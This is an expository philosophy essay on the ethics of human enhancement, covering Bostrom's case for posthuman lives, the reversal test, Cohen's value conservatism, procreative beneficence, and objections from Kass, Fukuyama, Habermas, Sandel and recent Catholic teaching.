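2. Those who have most of these goods, and so know them best, usually want more.
3. It would be a strange coincidence if further gains stopped being worthwhile exactly where the present human range ends.
4. So some posthuman degrees of health, understanding or feeling would probably be very valuable.
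5. Most people could gain them while remaining the same person and keeping their main commitments.
6. So becoming posthuman could be very good for most people.

The evidence is best for health. Workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, and economists have used this extra pay to estimate the "value of a statistical life" in the United States at about $7 million. At that value, 10,000 workers would each want about $700 to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Old people also tend to want more life. In one study, researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. About 41% would give up no time, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom argues that 90-year-olds can judge better than 20-year-olds whether life at 90 is worth continuing.

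Surveys of younger people seem to show the opposite. In one, only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% of the same respondents said reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. Bostrom concludes that behaviour is a better guide than stated wishes. The inconsistency weakens surveys equally as evidence for and against longer lives.

The case for greater understanding relies more on guesswork. Gifted musicians seem to him at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music. Fame and money might explain this, so he imagines prisoners in lifelong solitary confinement with books, instruments and paints, and expects that the most talented would still work hardest at their art. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that some people may have become skilled because they already had an unusually strong desire to improve.

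His argument about emotion again starts from what people already do, such as meditating to become calmer, fighting irrational fears and trying to respond to others with more sympathy. Because many people eagerly seek such improvements, he expects they would also find posthuman levels of emotional capacity highly attractive, if such levels are possible. Some of the gains might be entirely new feelings. Just as children cannot see why adults make so much fuss about romantic love, adults may be unable to see the appeal of feelings that no human brain can yet produce. The comparison makes such feelings conceivable but does not show that they are possible.

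The third step also draws on the large number of lives that posthumans could lead. Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. If someone climbed the ridge and saw plains, forests and a sea, the tribe could reasonably expect to find something valuable there. It could also expect new dangers, so the analogy supports becoming posthuman only if people can steer towards the good possibilities.

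The philosopher Nicholas Agar attacks the fifth step because he doubts that radical enhancement would serve the interests of the person who undergoes it. Bostrom replies that children change enormously as they grow up, and that nobody thinks this is bad for them. He allows for exceptions, such as a man whose wife opposes his becoming posthuman more than anything else, and who is so devoted to her that he would never do what she most opposes.

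Bostrom acknowledges that people can want things that are bad for them and that even the best-placed judges can be wrong. He claims only to have given a reason that further evidence could defeat. To defeat it, a critic would have to find, for example, some mistake that healthy 90-year-olds make when they want another healthy year.

### Yudkowsky on life and Pearce on suffering

Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the ordinary belief that saving lives and restoring health is good. Nearly everyone would pull an unconscious six-year-old off a railway line, or cure a 45-year-old of a disabling illness. Yudkowsky sees no age at which this should change, so he thinks it would also be good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age and to keep a 150-year-old well. For him, transhumanism is humanism without exceptions. He thinks anyone who believes that more healthy life stops being good at some age should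 be able to name the age and explain why.

Yudkowsky reasons the same way about intelligence. Suppose that lead in the environment threatens to lower a boy's IQ from 120 to 110. Most people would want to protect him. His sister has an IQ of 110, and a safe treatment could raise hers to 120. He argues that if 120 is better than 110 for the boy, it is better for his sister too.

This view is appealingly simple, but not everything good stays good in larger amounts. An extra four inches of height might bring no benefit if everyone gained them. The boy would also lose something he already has, while his sister would only miss a gain. Many people think preventing a loss matters more than providing an equal benefit, and Yudkowsky's examples do not show that they are wrong.

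David Pearce's case for abolishing suffering begins with the moral premise that misery is bad for whoever feels it, which few people would dispute. His second premise is that natural selection favoured anxiety and discontent where these helped animals to reproduce, and that people tend to drift back towards their usual mood after good or bad fortune. Better living conditions therefore cannot end suffering by themselves, and Pearce concludes that humans should change the biology that produces it.

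Some people already suffer far less than others for genetic reasons. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom researchers described in 2019, feels almost no pain and very little anxiety. She has burned herself without noticing until she smelled her skin. The obvious objection to Pearce's plan is that people born unable to feel any pain often injure themselves badly. Pearce answers that "gradients of bliss" could provide the warning instead. Bostrom thinks this might work for minds built differently from human ones, but nobody has shown that a slightly less pleasant feeling would make a person pull a hand off a stove in time. Pearce's premises strongly support treating chronic pain and depression, which is therapy, but removing all suffering also requires assuming that something harmless could protect people as pain does.

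### The reversal test

Critics can agree that intelligence benefits the person who has it and still expect more of it to make the world worse. They have predicted that cleverer people would get bored more easily, compete more fiercely and invent deadlier weapons. Nobody can calculate the long-run effects of such a change, so both sides depend partly on intuition. Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue in *The Reversal Test* that status quo bias distorts many of these intuitions. They define the bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs.

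Psychologists and economists have found evidence of this bias in many settings. In one study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one group had a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered each group a choice of six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the reliable supply, 60% chose to keep their service and only 6% chose the other group's cheaper one. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58% chose to keep their service and 6% chose the more reliable one.

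The reversal test checks for status quo bias. If someone thinks that raising a trait would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, they should explain why the present level is better than both a higher and a lower one. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect the bias.

The reasoning behind the test is partly mathematical. Let V(x) be how good the overall consequences are when the average level of the trait is x, and let a be the present level. Someone who opposes any small change h in either direction believes that:

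V(a + h) < V(a) and V(a − h) < V(a)

The present level is then a local optimum, a peak on the curve. Most points on a typical curve are on a slope, where a small move in one direction or the other would be an improvement. It would be a coincidence for the present level to fall on a peak unless some process had brought it there.

Some critics fear that more intelligent people would build worse weapons. If this were a decisive reason to keep intelligence from rising, mild brain damage for everyone might make the world safer. Hardly anyone believes that, and Bostrom and Ord note that practically everyone would think it foolish to eat lead paint. Other critics say that universal enhancement would be pointless because nobody would get ahead if everyone gained equally. By the same reasoning, nobody would fall behind if everyone lost ten IQ points, yet fewer people would be able to design a vaccine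 or run a power station.

Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to inequality. If only the rich could afford an enhancement, a critic might prefer that nobody had it. But few people think society would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage, even though this would reduce their advantage. The test works differently for people of average wealth and ability. Raising or lowering their intelligence would make society less equal, so the critic can explain why both changes are bad in that respect.

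Some opponents of enhancement pass the test. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who values openness to children as gifts, seems to believe that parents already control their children too much. His position is consistent because he would want parents to have less control than they do now. The US President's Council on Bioethics did less well, since it raised worries about much longer lives but said it would not want to shorten present ones. Bostrom and Ord complain that it never explained why both changes would be bad.

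The test is much less informative about radical enhancement. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it gives a less definite result for a large change, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Someone could sensibly favour a gain of five IQ points and doubt the value of a gain of 500.

### The poisoned water

Bostrom and Ord then add a thought experiment they call the double reversal test. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should use it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. The therapy will still work, so everyone will gradually become more intelligent than people were before the disaster.

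Suppose the average IQ was 100, the poison lowers it by five points and the therapy raises it by five. The average stays at 100 until the water clears, then rises to 105. Someone who thinks 105 is worse than 100 seems to have a reason to put more poison in the water, which is absurd. Leaving the water clean has the same result as giving the therapy to a population that was never poisoned, so if 105 is a good outcome in one case, it should be good in the other.

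The example separates two meanings of "status quo" that normally coincide: the present level of the trait and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. When the poison fades, people can preserve the present level only by intervening. If they would rather let intelligence rise, they were not attached to an average of 100.

One objection is that poisoning people is wrong in itself, so refusing to do it does not show that a higher average would be better. Bostrom and Ord accept that there may be a moral difference between acting and allowing, and say their argument concerns only consequences. Asking whether to regret that the poison is going away, instead of whether to add poison, avoids the problem. A critic who thinks an average of 105 would be worse should regret the return of clean water.

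The authors also imagine a series of such disasters, each followed by the therapy and then by recovery from the poison. Average intelligence would end up far above today's, and they ask at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. This extends the argument towards radical enhancement, but the therapy in the story is always safe, whereas real enhancements would become less predictable as they moved further beyond human experience.

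### When keeping the present level makes sense

Someone can pass the simple reversal test by pointing to the disruption a change would cause. The United States might be better off with metric units and still have good reason not to switch. Similarly, if everyone became four inches taller, people would need new clothes, vehicles and buildings, with no obvious benefit in return. Bostrom and Ord agree that keeping the present height could be better. Higher intelligence would also be disruptive, since schools might have to rewrite their courses and some parents would struggle to keep up with their children. But societies would go through most of this disruption only once, while the benefits would continue.

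A stronger reply is that enhancement is risky. For example, an enhancement with a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 200 units of harm has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11, so a cautious person should refuse it even though it would probably help. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unexpected benefits could be enormous as well. They picture a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as people are now. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or science. Greater intelligence might also help prevent other disasters, such as pandemics.

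The *Australopithecus* story is less persuasive than it looks, because it describes a change already known to have produced things modern humans enjoy. The risk also deserves more weight when people can't undo a mistake, as with a bad edit to an embryo, than when they can stop, as with a drug that sharpens attention.

### Why evolution has not already done it

Evolution could explain why a trait is at its best level. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have eliminated hearts that were much too large or too small. In 2009 Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned this idea into a practical rule. Before accepting a proposed enhancement, people should ask why, if it is so good, humans have not evolved it already. There are three kinds of satisfactory answer:

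- *Conditions have changed.* A larger or more active brain uses more energy. This was a serious cost when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries can now easily eat enough.
- *Natural selection favours reproduction over wellbeing.* Contraception gives people control over their lives, but selection would hardly favour a natural ability to avoid having children.
- *Natural selection could not get there.* It works through small steps, and a step that does harm tends to disappear even if it would have led somewhere better. On one hypothesis, humans still have an appendix because a slightly smaller one would become inflamed more often, although having none would be safer still.

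If none of these answers fits, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. A pill that stopped people forgetting anything would need one of these answers, since forgetting may help the brain pick out what matters. For intelligence, all three are plausible. Bostrom and Ord add that literacy and abstract reasoning are far more useful in modern life than they were on the savanna, and that caesarean sections have relaxed the limit the birth canal once placed on the size of babies' heads. Still, the genetic links between higher IQ and both autism and anorexia suggest that higher intelligence has drawbacks other than the need for more food. Evolutionary explanations are easy to invent, so the rule is more useful for deciding where to look for side effects than for showing that there are none.

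*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) defends the bias itself on evolutionary grounds, suggesting that such inborn inclinations probably still have some adaptive value. That may be so, but Bostrom and Sandberg's first answer applies here too. Caution that protected people who lived close to starvation could do more harm than good in a society that can test a treatment on volunteers first.

### Cohen's defence of what already exists

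All these replies concern how well things would turn out. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) instead defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a political philosopher mostly known for left-wing views. His argument does not depend on human nature being sacred or a gift.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain the idea with an example. Suppose Michelangelo had carved his *David* from a unique material, and could destroy it to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, he would have a reason to refuse, because *David* matters as the particular thing it is and not just for how beautiful it is. People also value things because of their own connection to them, so a bride may keep her wedding dress even if she could exchange it for a finer one.

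Cohen extended this thought to humanity. In a passage that Pugh and colleagues quote, he considers a genetic change that would eliminate envy. He says he would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, partly because they belong to the "package" that makes human beings the particular creatures people cherish.

*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) shows how this helps a critic pass the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence can say that either change would damage something valuable that already exists, such as a way of life or a culture's understanding of itself. This also removes the apparent coincidence, because the present level (*a* in the earlier notation) gains value from being the present level, so value can peak wherever a society happens to be. If humans had evolved to be more or less intelligent, they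 would have had the same kind of reason to stay that way.

Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reason to preserve what exists may be weaker than the reasons to change it. The poisoned water case suggests that the reason to preserve is quite weak when the change is a modest gain in intelligence. When the poison fades, people's way of life is still adapted to an average IQ of 100, and Cohen's principle gives them some reason to protect that way of life. Yet very few people would see even a slight reason to keep the poison.

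Pugh and colleagues find further limits. Cohen held that justice always takes priority over conservation, so he could have supported an enhancement that gave disadvantaged people a fairer chance. Some enhancements also preserve valuable things. A drug that stopped a 72-year-old from declining would protect abilities he already has, and an envious husband might take a drug against envy to save his marriage. Institutions that people want to conserve can also change gradually. All Souls College in Oxford installed plumbing and electricity without losing its character, although a glass tower in its main quadrangle would damage that character. Danaher goes further in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, arguing that people may need biomedical enhancement to maintain their present values.

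Philosophers also disagree about whether Cohen's examples require his principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that historical significance can make a thing valuable. *David* might then be worth more than a more beautiful new statue, so someone who wanted only to maximise value would keep it. *Conservatism Reconsidered* agrees that the usual cases do not favour Cohen over more standard theories, but offers a new case that does. Human nature has a very long history, so a critic of enhancement can appeal to either Cohen's principle or historical significance. Both support a preference for gradual change and some regret about what it replaces, but that falls far short of a case for banning enhancement.

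### From permission to duty

If an enhancement would be good for someone, and no objection outweighs the benefit, that person has a reason to choose it and others need a good reason to stop them. Bostrom similarly describes the transhumanist position as the view that people should have wide access to these technologies and broad discretion over which to use on themselves. This is a case for letting people enhance themselves, but what it permits depends on the risks to others, which Bostrom leaves out of his argument about the value of posthuman lives.

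A duty to enhance oneself does not follow, because people are usually free to turn down things that would be good for them. Learning the piano would enrich many lives, but those who never learn do nothing wrong. Competent patients may even refuse treatment that would save their lives. Someone who believed that everyone must always bring about the best possible outcome could derive a duty to enhance, but would also have to accept many other demanding duties.

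The reversal test does not close the gap either. Bostrom and Ord ask only whether the long-term consequences of enhancement would be good, and leave open whether there are moral limits on how people may bring them about. A higher average intelligence might benefit the world, and it might still be wrong to put an intelligence drug in the water supply. In *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*, Giubilini and Sanyal (2015) treat whether enhancement is permissible and whether it is obligatory as separate issues.

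Julian Savulescu, one of Cohen's critics, made the best-known attempt to establish a duty. His principle of procreative beneficence, proposed in 2001, holds that parents who can choose among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life, given the available information. He imagines a couple with two IVF embryos that are identical except that one has a predisposition to asthma. He argues that the couple should choose the other embryo because they have a reason to do so and no reason not to. He applies the same reasoning to genes that affect intelligence, and Bostrom and Ord note that he thinks the obligation holds even if society as a whole gains nothing.

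The main objection is that parents who ignore the principle seem to wrong nobody. If the couple choose the embryo with the predisposition, the child may have asthma but can still have a good life. That child could not have had a healthier life, because choosing the other embryo would have produced a different person, and the other embryo never becomes someone who could complain.

Savulescu's defenders can reply that an act may be wrong without making any particular person worse off. Suppose a woman has rubella, which can seriously harm a fetus, and could avoid the danger by waiting a few months to conceive. Most people think she should wait, even though she would then have a different child. This is a good reply, but it shows only that parents have a reason to avoid serious, preventable harm. Savulescu needs the much stronger claim that parents should choose the best life available. The philosopher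 Robert Sparrow has drawn the awkward conclusion that parents who aimed only at the best expected life might have to choose girls every time, because women live longer than men on average.

In 2009 Savulescu and Guy Kahane defended the principle as one moral reason among several, which the parents' own interests or the welfare of others could outweigh. On that reading it requires little of most couples today, because choosing among embryos may add about three IQ points on average, according to the 2019 estimate, and couples who do not already need IVF would have to go through it. The principle also concerns which child to have. Selecting an embryo does not enhance any child, so even a firm duty to select would not oblige parents to alter a child they already have, or adults to alter themselves.

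## Whether human nature has a value worth protecting

Bioconservatives can accept that an enhancement would benefit its recipient and still oppose it, because they think it would damage something valuable in human nature. Cohen's defence of existing things supports a mild version of this view, which justifies caution and some regret. Several writers have looked for a value strong enough to justify prohibiting such enhancements.

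### Kass on repugnance

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and many people were disgusted by the idea of cloning a human. Leon Kass, an American physician and ethicist who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, thought people should take this disgust seriously. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, he admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words.

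His best example is incest between a father and daughter. Even if both consent, most people think it wrong, and an explanation that mentions only the genetic risks of inbreeding seems to miss the point. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Some acts are wrong even though nobody can fully explain why.
2. People recognise the wrongness of these acts through repugnance.
3. Human cloning provokes the same kind of repugnance.
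4. So people have good reason to think human cloning is wrong, even without a full explanation.

Kass's appeal to repugnance works only if repugnance is a fairly reliable guide, and its record is poor. *The Yuck Factor and the Evolution of Moral Disgust* (Darwinian Conservatism, 2009) notes his critics' objection that disgust has also supported racism and anti-Semitism. Many white Americans once felt disgust at interracial marriage. People who think incest is wrong but interracial marriage is not need a reason beyond disgust, and once they have that reason, the disgust adds little.

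Disgust also fades. Kass argued against IVF in a medical journal in 1971, and more than ten million people have since been born through it. He can reply that people sometimes get used to bad things, but then neither disgust nor its absence proves much about whether a practice is bad. Repugnance is a good reason to examine a practice more closely, but not to ban it. The argument also wouldn't apply to much of transhumanism, since few people feel disgust at the prospect of a better memory or thirty more healthy years.

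Kass (2003) made a broader case in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, where he argues that what matters most is whether enhancement is good in itself. He doesn't think either of the usual objections, danger and unequal access, is the main problem. Free people may accept considerable risks for something they badly want, he argues, and if enhancement dehumanises people, it makes little sense to complain that the poor will miss out. He compares this complaint to that of a diner who says the food is contaminated and then asks why the portions are so small.

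Leon Kass argues that each species has a given nature and that people should respect their own. Turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, he says, and turning him into more than a man might do so as well. Bostrom quotes this passage in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) and answers that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, which people are wise to refuse. He adds that human nature is also a source of murder, torture and racism.

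The cockroach example is weak for another reason. The man's fate would be terrible because he could no longer talk, think or love his family, and these losses would be just as bad if a brain injury caused them and he stayed biologically human. Someone who gained fifty healthy years would lose none of these abilities. Kass needs an example in which a person keeps everything they care about and is still worse off because they no longer have a human nature.

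### Fukuyama and Factor X

Fukuyama's argument concerns politics more than individual lives. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he imagines stripping away everything accidental about a person, such as skin colour, wealth, sex and talent. He thinks an essential human quality would remain, which entitles everyone to a minimum of respect, and he calls it Factor X. It is not any single capacity, such as reason, language or emotion, but all of them combined in a human whole. He reasons that:

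1. People have equal rights because they all share Factor X.
2. Factor X depends on the genetic nature that humans have in common.
3. Enhancement could change that nature in some people and not in others.
4. So enhancement threatens the basis of equal rights.

Bostrom replies that societies have repeatedly extended full moral status to people who once lacked it, including men without property, women and people who were not white, and could do the same for posthumans. He also distinguishes dignity as basic moral status, which everyone has equally, from dignity as excellence or nobility, which people have to different degrees. A posthuman might be more excellent than anyone alive today without anyone else losing their basic moral status.

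The political philosopher John Rawls used the image of a circle to explain how people with unequal abilities can have equal status. Every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however far it is from the centre. If respect requires only a minimum capacity for moral choice, a person with twice the usual memory is owed the same respect as everyone else. This weakens the argument that different natures would lead to unequal rights, although enhanced people might still claim a higher status for themselves.

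If being a person requires advanced cognitive capacities, newborn babies and people with advanced dementia may not qualify. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter, 2017) describes a proposal by the philosopher Joseph Vukov that would include them, under which an individual is a person if they belong to a natural kind whose members normally have some advanced cognitive capacity. A woman with advanced dementia would count as a person because humans normally can reason, even though she no longer can. Posthumans and intelligent robots could qualify in the same way, whereas a rule that only humans are persons would exclude them however well they reasoned.

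In Vukov's sense, a natural kind must have a normal way of functioning, which is why a dog can be impaired but a circle cannot. If this is right, his account secures equal status for disabled people, as any theory of equal rights should, without requiring everyone to share one nature. But it assumes that a species has a normal way of functioning, and the biology of species complicates that assumption.

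### Species without essences

An essence is a property that every member of a kind has, that nothing else has, and that explains what the members are like. Gold is the standard example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, nothing else does, and this number explains how gold behaves. If humans had such an essence, changing it would turn a person into something else, and bioconservatives would have a clear line to defend.

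Most philosophers of biology think that no trait defines a species in the way that having 79 protons defines an atom of gold. David Hull gave the best-known version of the case in *On Human Nature* (1986). Evolution works on differences between the members of a species, so variation is part of how species exist and not a defect in some members. Even if every human shared a trait today, it could become rare among their descendants, and that alone would not make those descendants a new species. Biologists generally assign organisms to species by ancestry. A child who never learns to speak is human because her parents are, and a creature from another planet would not be human even if it looked and talked exactly like one.

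This makes Factor X hard to defend as an essence. It also removes one fear about enhancement, since a child with edited genes would have human ancestors and so be as human as anyone else. But if belonging to the species depends mainly on ancestry, it is harder to see why it should matter so much morally. The creature from another planet would surely deserve respect if it could suffer, reason and keep promises.

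Fukuyama could answer that his view does not require a human essence. His book defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and arise from genes, which allows for exceptions. The philosopher Edouard Machery defended a similar idea in *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), defining human nature as the properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. This definition includes walking on two legs, although some people cannot walk, but excludes the nearly universal belief that water is wet, because people learn it from experience.

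Machery's notion is useful for description and prediction. It can support the claim that humans typically form close attachments, and therefore the warning that a drug that removed the need for company would probably disrupt many other parts of a person's life. It can also help establish the usual range of a trait, which is needed to identify a posthuman capacity. But it does not show whether a typical trait is good, and Machery accepts that a person can lack one without anything being wrong with them.

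For the same reason, Vukov cannot rely on a statistical idea of normality. If "normally" meant "in most cases", and a virus destroyed the reasoning of nine people in ten, humans would no longer normally reason, and even the people who had escaped the virus would stop being persons. Vukov therefore has to say how humans *should* function, and a count of how most of them do function cannot establish that.

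### Buchanan on the good and bad in human nature

Even if Machery is right that human nature exists, it may not be worth preserving as a whole. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009) that it contains both good and bad characteristics, so changing it, or even destroying it, is not wrong in itself. Whether a change is wrong depends on which characteristics it affects and what happens as a result.

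If the tendency to distrust outsiders is widespread and evolved, it belongs to human nature in Machery's sense, yet hardly anyone would call this a reason to keep it. A critic may answer that good and bad traits are connected, so weakening distrust of strangers might also weaken loyalty to friends. This is a reasonable worry about one particular change, but researchers could study it, and the answer might differ for other traits. Buchanan sees no reason to assume that removing any bad trait would endanger the good ones so much that nobody should try.

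Buchanan also considers the deeper objection that if people changed their nature, they might lose the standard by which they judge what is good. What is good for humans seems to depend on their nature, since friendship would mean little to a creature with no need for others. He answers that people already use a conception of the good to judge human nature itself, as when they condemn cruelty that comes easily to them. This answer seems right for small changes. It is less reassuring if an intervention also changes how people judge, because someone who no longer cares about friendship may be perfectly satisfied with the change.

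Buchanan concludes that people could drop talk of human nature from this debate and discuss the specific benefits and harms of enhancement instead. That would remove most of Kass's and Fukuyama's case against enhancement. It would weaken the case of two other critics less, because their arguments depend mainly on how parents and children should treat one another.

### Habermas on designed children

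In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that choosing a child's genes could damage the child's freedom. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. To live as a free and equal person, someone must be able to regard herself as the sole author of her own life.
2. A child whose parents chose her genes to give her certain talents carries their intention in her body, and can neither dispute it with them nor undo it.
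3. So she may be unable to regard herself as sole author of her life, and she does not stand on equal terms with the people who designed her.

Habermas contrasts choosing a child's genes with upbringing. A girl whose parents push her to become a violinist can argue with them and eventually quit. If they had also chosen genes for musical ability, she could still quit, but she would always have the genes they chose for that purpose. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably presume that the child would agree. He thinks this hypothetical consent does not extend to choosing talents.

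The most serious difficulty for Habermas's argument is that nobody chooses their own genes. A girl who inherits musical ability by chance did not choose it any more than a girl whose parents selected it, and both can ignore it. Habermas can answer that only the second girl's ability is part of someone else's plan for her. But it is unclear why that plan should make her less free if it doesn't reduce what she can do. Bostrom argues that health, intelligence and self-control usually open more paths in life than they close. Upbringing can be irreversible too, since a child cannot undo her first language or the first five years of her education.

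This reply works better for some traits than others. Good health helps with almost any plan, so parents who choose it leave the child's future open. Parents who selected a very small build to produce a jockey would close off many other futures, and their daughter could fairly resent it. Kass gives a milder example of musician parents who select a child with genes for perfect pitch. Habermas's objection is most convincing against narrow designs like these, and a rule that parents may choose only broadly useful traits would meet much of his concern.

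Current technology also gives parents less control than he feared. Genetic scores only loosely predict how one child will turn out, so a girl whose parents chose her embryo by score would have little reason to think they had decided the course of her life.

Habermas gives no reason to stop an adult from enhancing herself, since she would be acting on her own intention. But his concern applies to companies and governments as well as parents. A company or government that altered people's genes to suit its own plans would have even less claim than a parent to know what they would have agreed to.

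### Sandel on mastery and gifts

Michael Sandel, whose position passes the reversal test, thinks that a focus on the child's freedom misses the main problem. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he objects to the drive to master nature, including human nature, that he sees behind enhancement. He thinks good parents appreciate their children as gifts and accept that they cannot order them to specification. He calls this attitude "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William May. Sandel argues that trying to control children's traits will make people less able to appreciate what they did not choose.

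Sandel expects this change of attitude to make parents responsible for traits that they once left to chance, so other people might blame them for having a child with a disability. He also expects people to become less willing to help one another. People share the costs of illness through insurance partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If successful people came to think of their abilities as their own achievement, they might see less reason to share with those who had done worse.

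Sandel says that people can think of life as a gift without believing in God, just as sports fans call an athlete gifted. He seems right that humility does not require a giver, since a person can recognise that she did nothing to earn her talents, whether they came from God or from chance. But it is harder to explain without a giver why she should leave them as they are.

The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel in 2005 that a bad attitude does not make an act wrong. A man who gives money to a hospital only to win praise has a poor motive, but the donation still helps the patients and he is free to make it. People who want enhancement also may not have the attitude Sandel describes. Someone who takes a drug to keep her memory sharp probably wants to remember things, and may have no interest in mastering nature.

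Sandel's position depends heavily on the line between therapy and enhancement. Like enhancement, vaccination and surgery are attempts to control nature, but he permits them because they protect or restore health. Kass, who shares many of his worries, considers the distinction inadequate for moral purposes. He points out that restoring a natural function can also be dubious, as when doctors help a man of 60 keep playing professional ice hockey.

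The remaining arguments are predictions about society. Parents of disabled children may well face more blame as embryo screening spreads, and governments could respond by protecting public support for disabled people. Such effects would be good reasons to regulate screening carefully, but they do not show that an enhancement is wrong in a society that deals with them.

### The Catholic position

The Catholic Church added two long treatments of the subject in 2026. In March, the Vatican published the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* The commission is a body of theologians that advises the Vatican's doctrinal office, so its text has less authority than a papal letter. Two months later, Leo XIV (2026) issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, which is a formal letter of papal teaching.

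Neither text opposes technology as such. The commission warns equally against praising only human strength and resigning oneself to every human limit. It defines transhumanism much as its supporters do, but calls the hope of achieving immortality through technology naive and arrogant. It uses "posthumanism" to mean something closer to Hayles's field, which it regards as a form of escapism. Leo describes both movements as islands in one archipelago, joined by a "sea" of shared assumptions about technology and the desire to overcome human limits.

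Leo's main concern is the outlook behind a technology. If people treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, he argues, they will find it easier to regard some lives as less useful or less worthy. They may then justify sacrifices in the name of progress, and the most vulnerable will bear them. This is a claim about how people behave, so it doesn't depend on theology, and the history of forced sterilisation supports it.

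But the eugenic laws gave officials power over people who had not consented, whereas most transhumanists want individuals to decide. Wanting to improve a condition also does not have to mean contempt for those who have it. Parents can hope for a treatment for their daughter's deafness without loving her any less. Leo's warning is most relevant where enhancement becomes so common that an unenhanced child looks like a failure.

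A second argument, made by Leo, is that humanity often flourishes through its limits, although people tend to see illness, old age and vulnerability as defects to correct. People learn compassion when they fall ill or lose someone, and they discover that others will stay with them. Eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire, because nobody can love without risking loss. This directly contradicts Pearce's programme. Pearce would have to show that a person could love her husband fully and feel nothing worse than a lower level of bliss when he died.

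People who do not share Leo's faith can also accept much of this, and a commentary in the National Catholic Register, *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026), describes his emphasis as more on humanism than on revelation. The argument may show that a life with no limits would lack something precious, but posthumans would still have limits. A woman who lived to 200 could lose more friends than anyone does today, and would still have to choose how to spend each year. The value of some limits does not show that people need the particular ones they were born with. Leo himself says it is right to relieve suffering.

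Theology becomes necessary when Leo moves from these observations to an absolute rule. He writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Observations about compassion could support a strong presumption, but it is difficult to get "never" from them, since some future change might preserve everything they describe. Three of the claims behind his position are religious:

- *Dignity is a gift.* The commission holds that infinite dignity results from a free gift that comes before anything a person does.
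- *Fulfilment comes through grace.* Leo accepts that people are called to become "more than human", but he believes that only God can bring this about.
- *Technology cannot do the same.* He quotes Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who held that this transformation "surpasses every capability of created nature". If so, no amount of engineering could achieve it.

A secular reader can reject all three and still accept what Leo says about vulnerable people. The claim that dignity does not depend on a person's abilities also implies that enhanced people have it as fully as anyone else, and that enhancement cannot destroy it. Catholic objections to enhancement must therefore rest on people's obligations regarding the gift they received.

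The scope of Leo's rule is also less clear than it first appears. Right after stating it, he welcomes technology that relieves suffering and opens new possibilities, as long as people keep the essence of their humanity, which he identifies as the capacity for relationship and love. A drug that kept Jeanne Calment vigorous at 122 need not have made her less capable of love, so it might pass Leo's test even though it would have made her posthuman.

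### Delio's criticism from within the Church

Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, agrees with Leo that people grow through their limits but thinks he misunderstands human nature. In an essay for the National Catholic Reporter, she focuses on his statement that people's duty in the age of AI is "to remain profoundly human". To her, the word "remain" suggests that the human person is already finished and needs only protection.

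Delio would replace "remain" with "become", an idea she takes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was a friend of Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. Teilhard saw humanity as the growing tip of an evolution towards greater complexity and consciousness. He expected human minds to converge in a shared sphere of thought, the "noosphere". Delio calls this ultrahumanism and contrasts it with transhumanism. In her account, transhumanists use technology to escape or perfect the individual body, while Teilhard thought technology could help people deepen a common life.

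Her criticism is sharper in the longer version, *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, published by the Center for Christogenesis. In it, she argues that Leo turns finitude from a condition people should embrace into a boundary they must not cross. Evolution has always crossed such boundaries, and humans exist only because an earlier form of life surpassed itself.

The biology is sound, and it fits Hull's case against fixed species. But evolution also produced parasites and drove most species that ever lived to extinction, so the fact that it produced humans does not show that the next change would be good. Delio acknowledges the danger, noting that Teilhard knew the convergence of minds could end in totalitarianism. She thinks only love could prevent this, so in practice she judges change by nearly the same standard as Leo.

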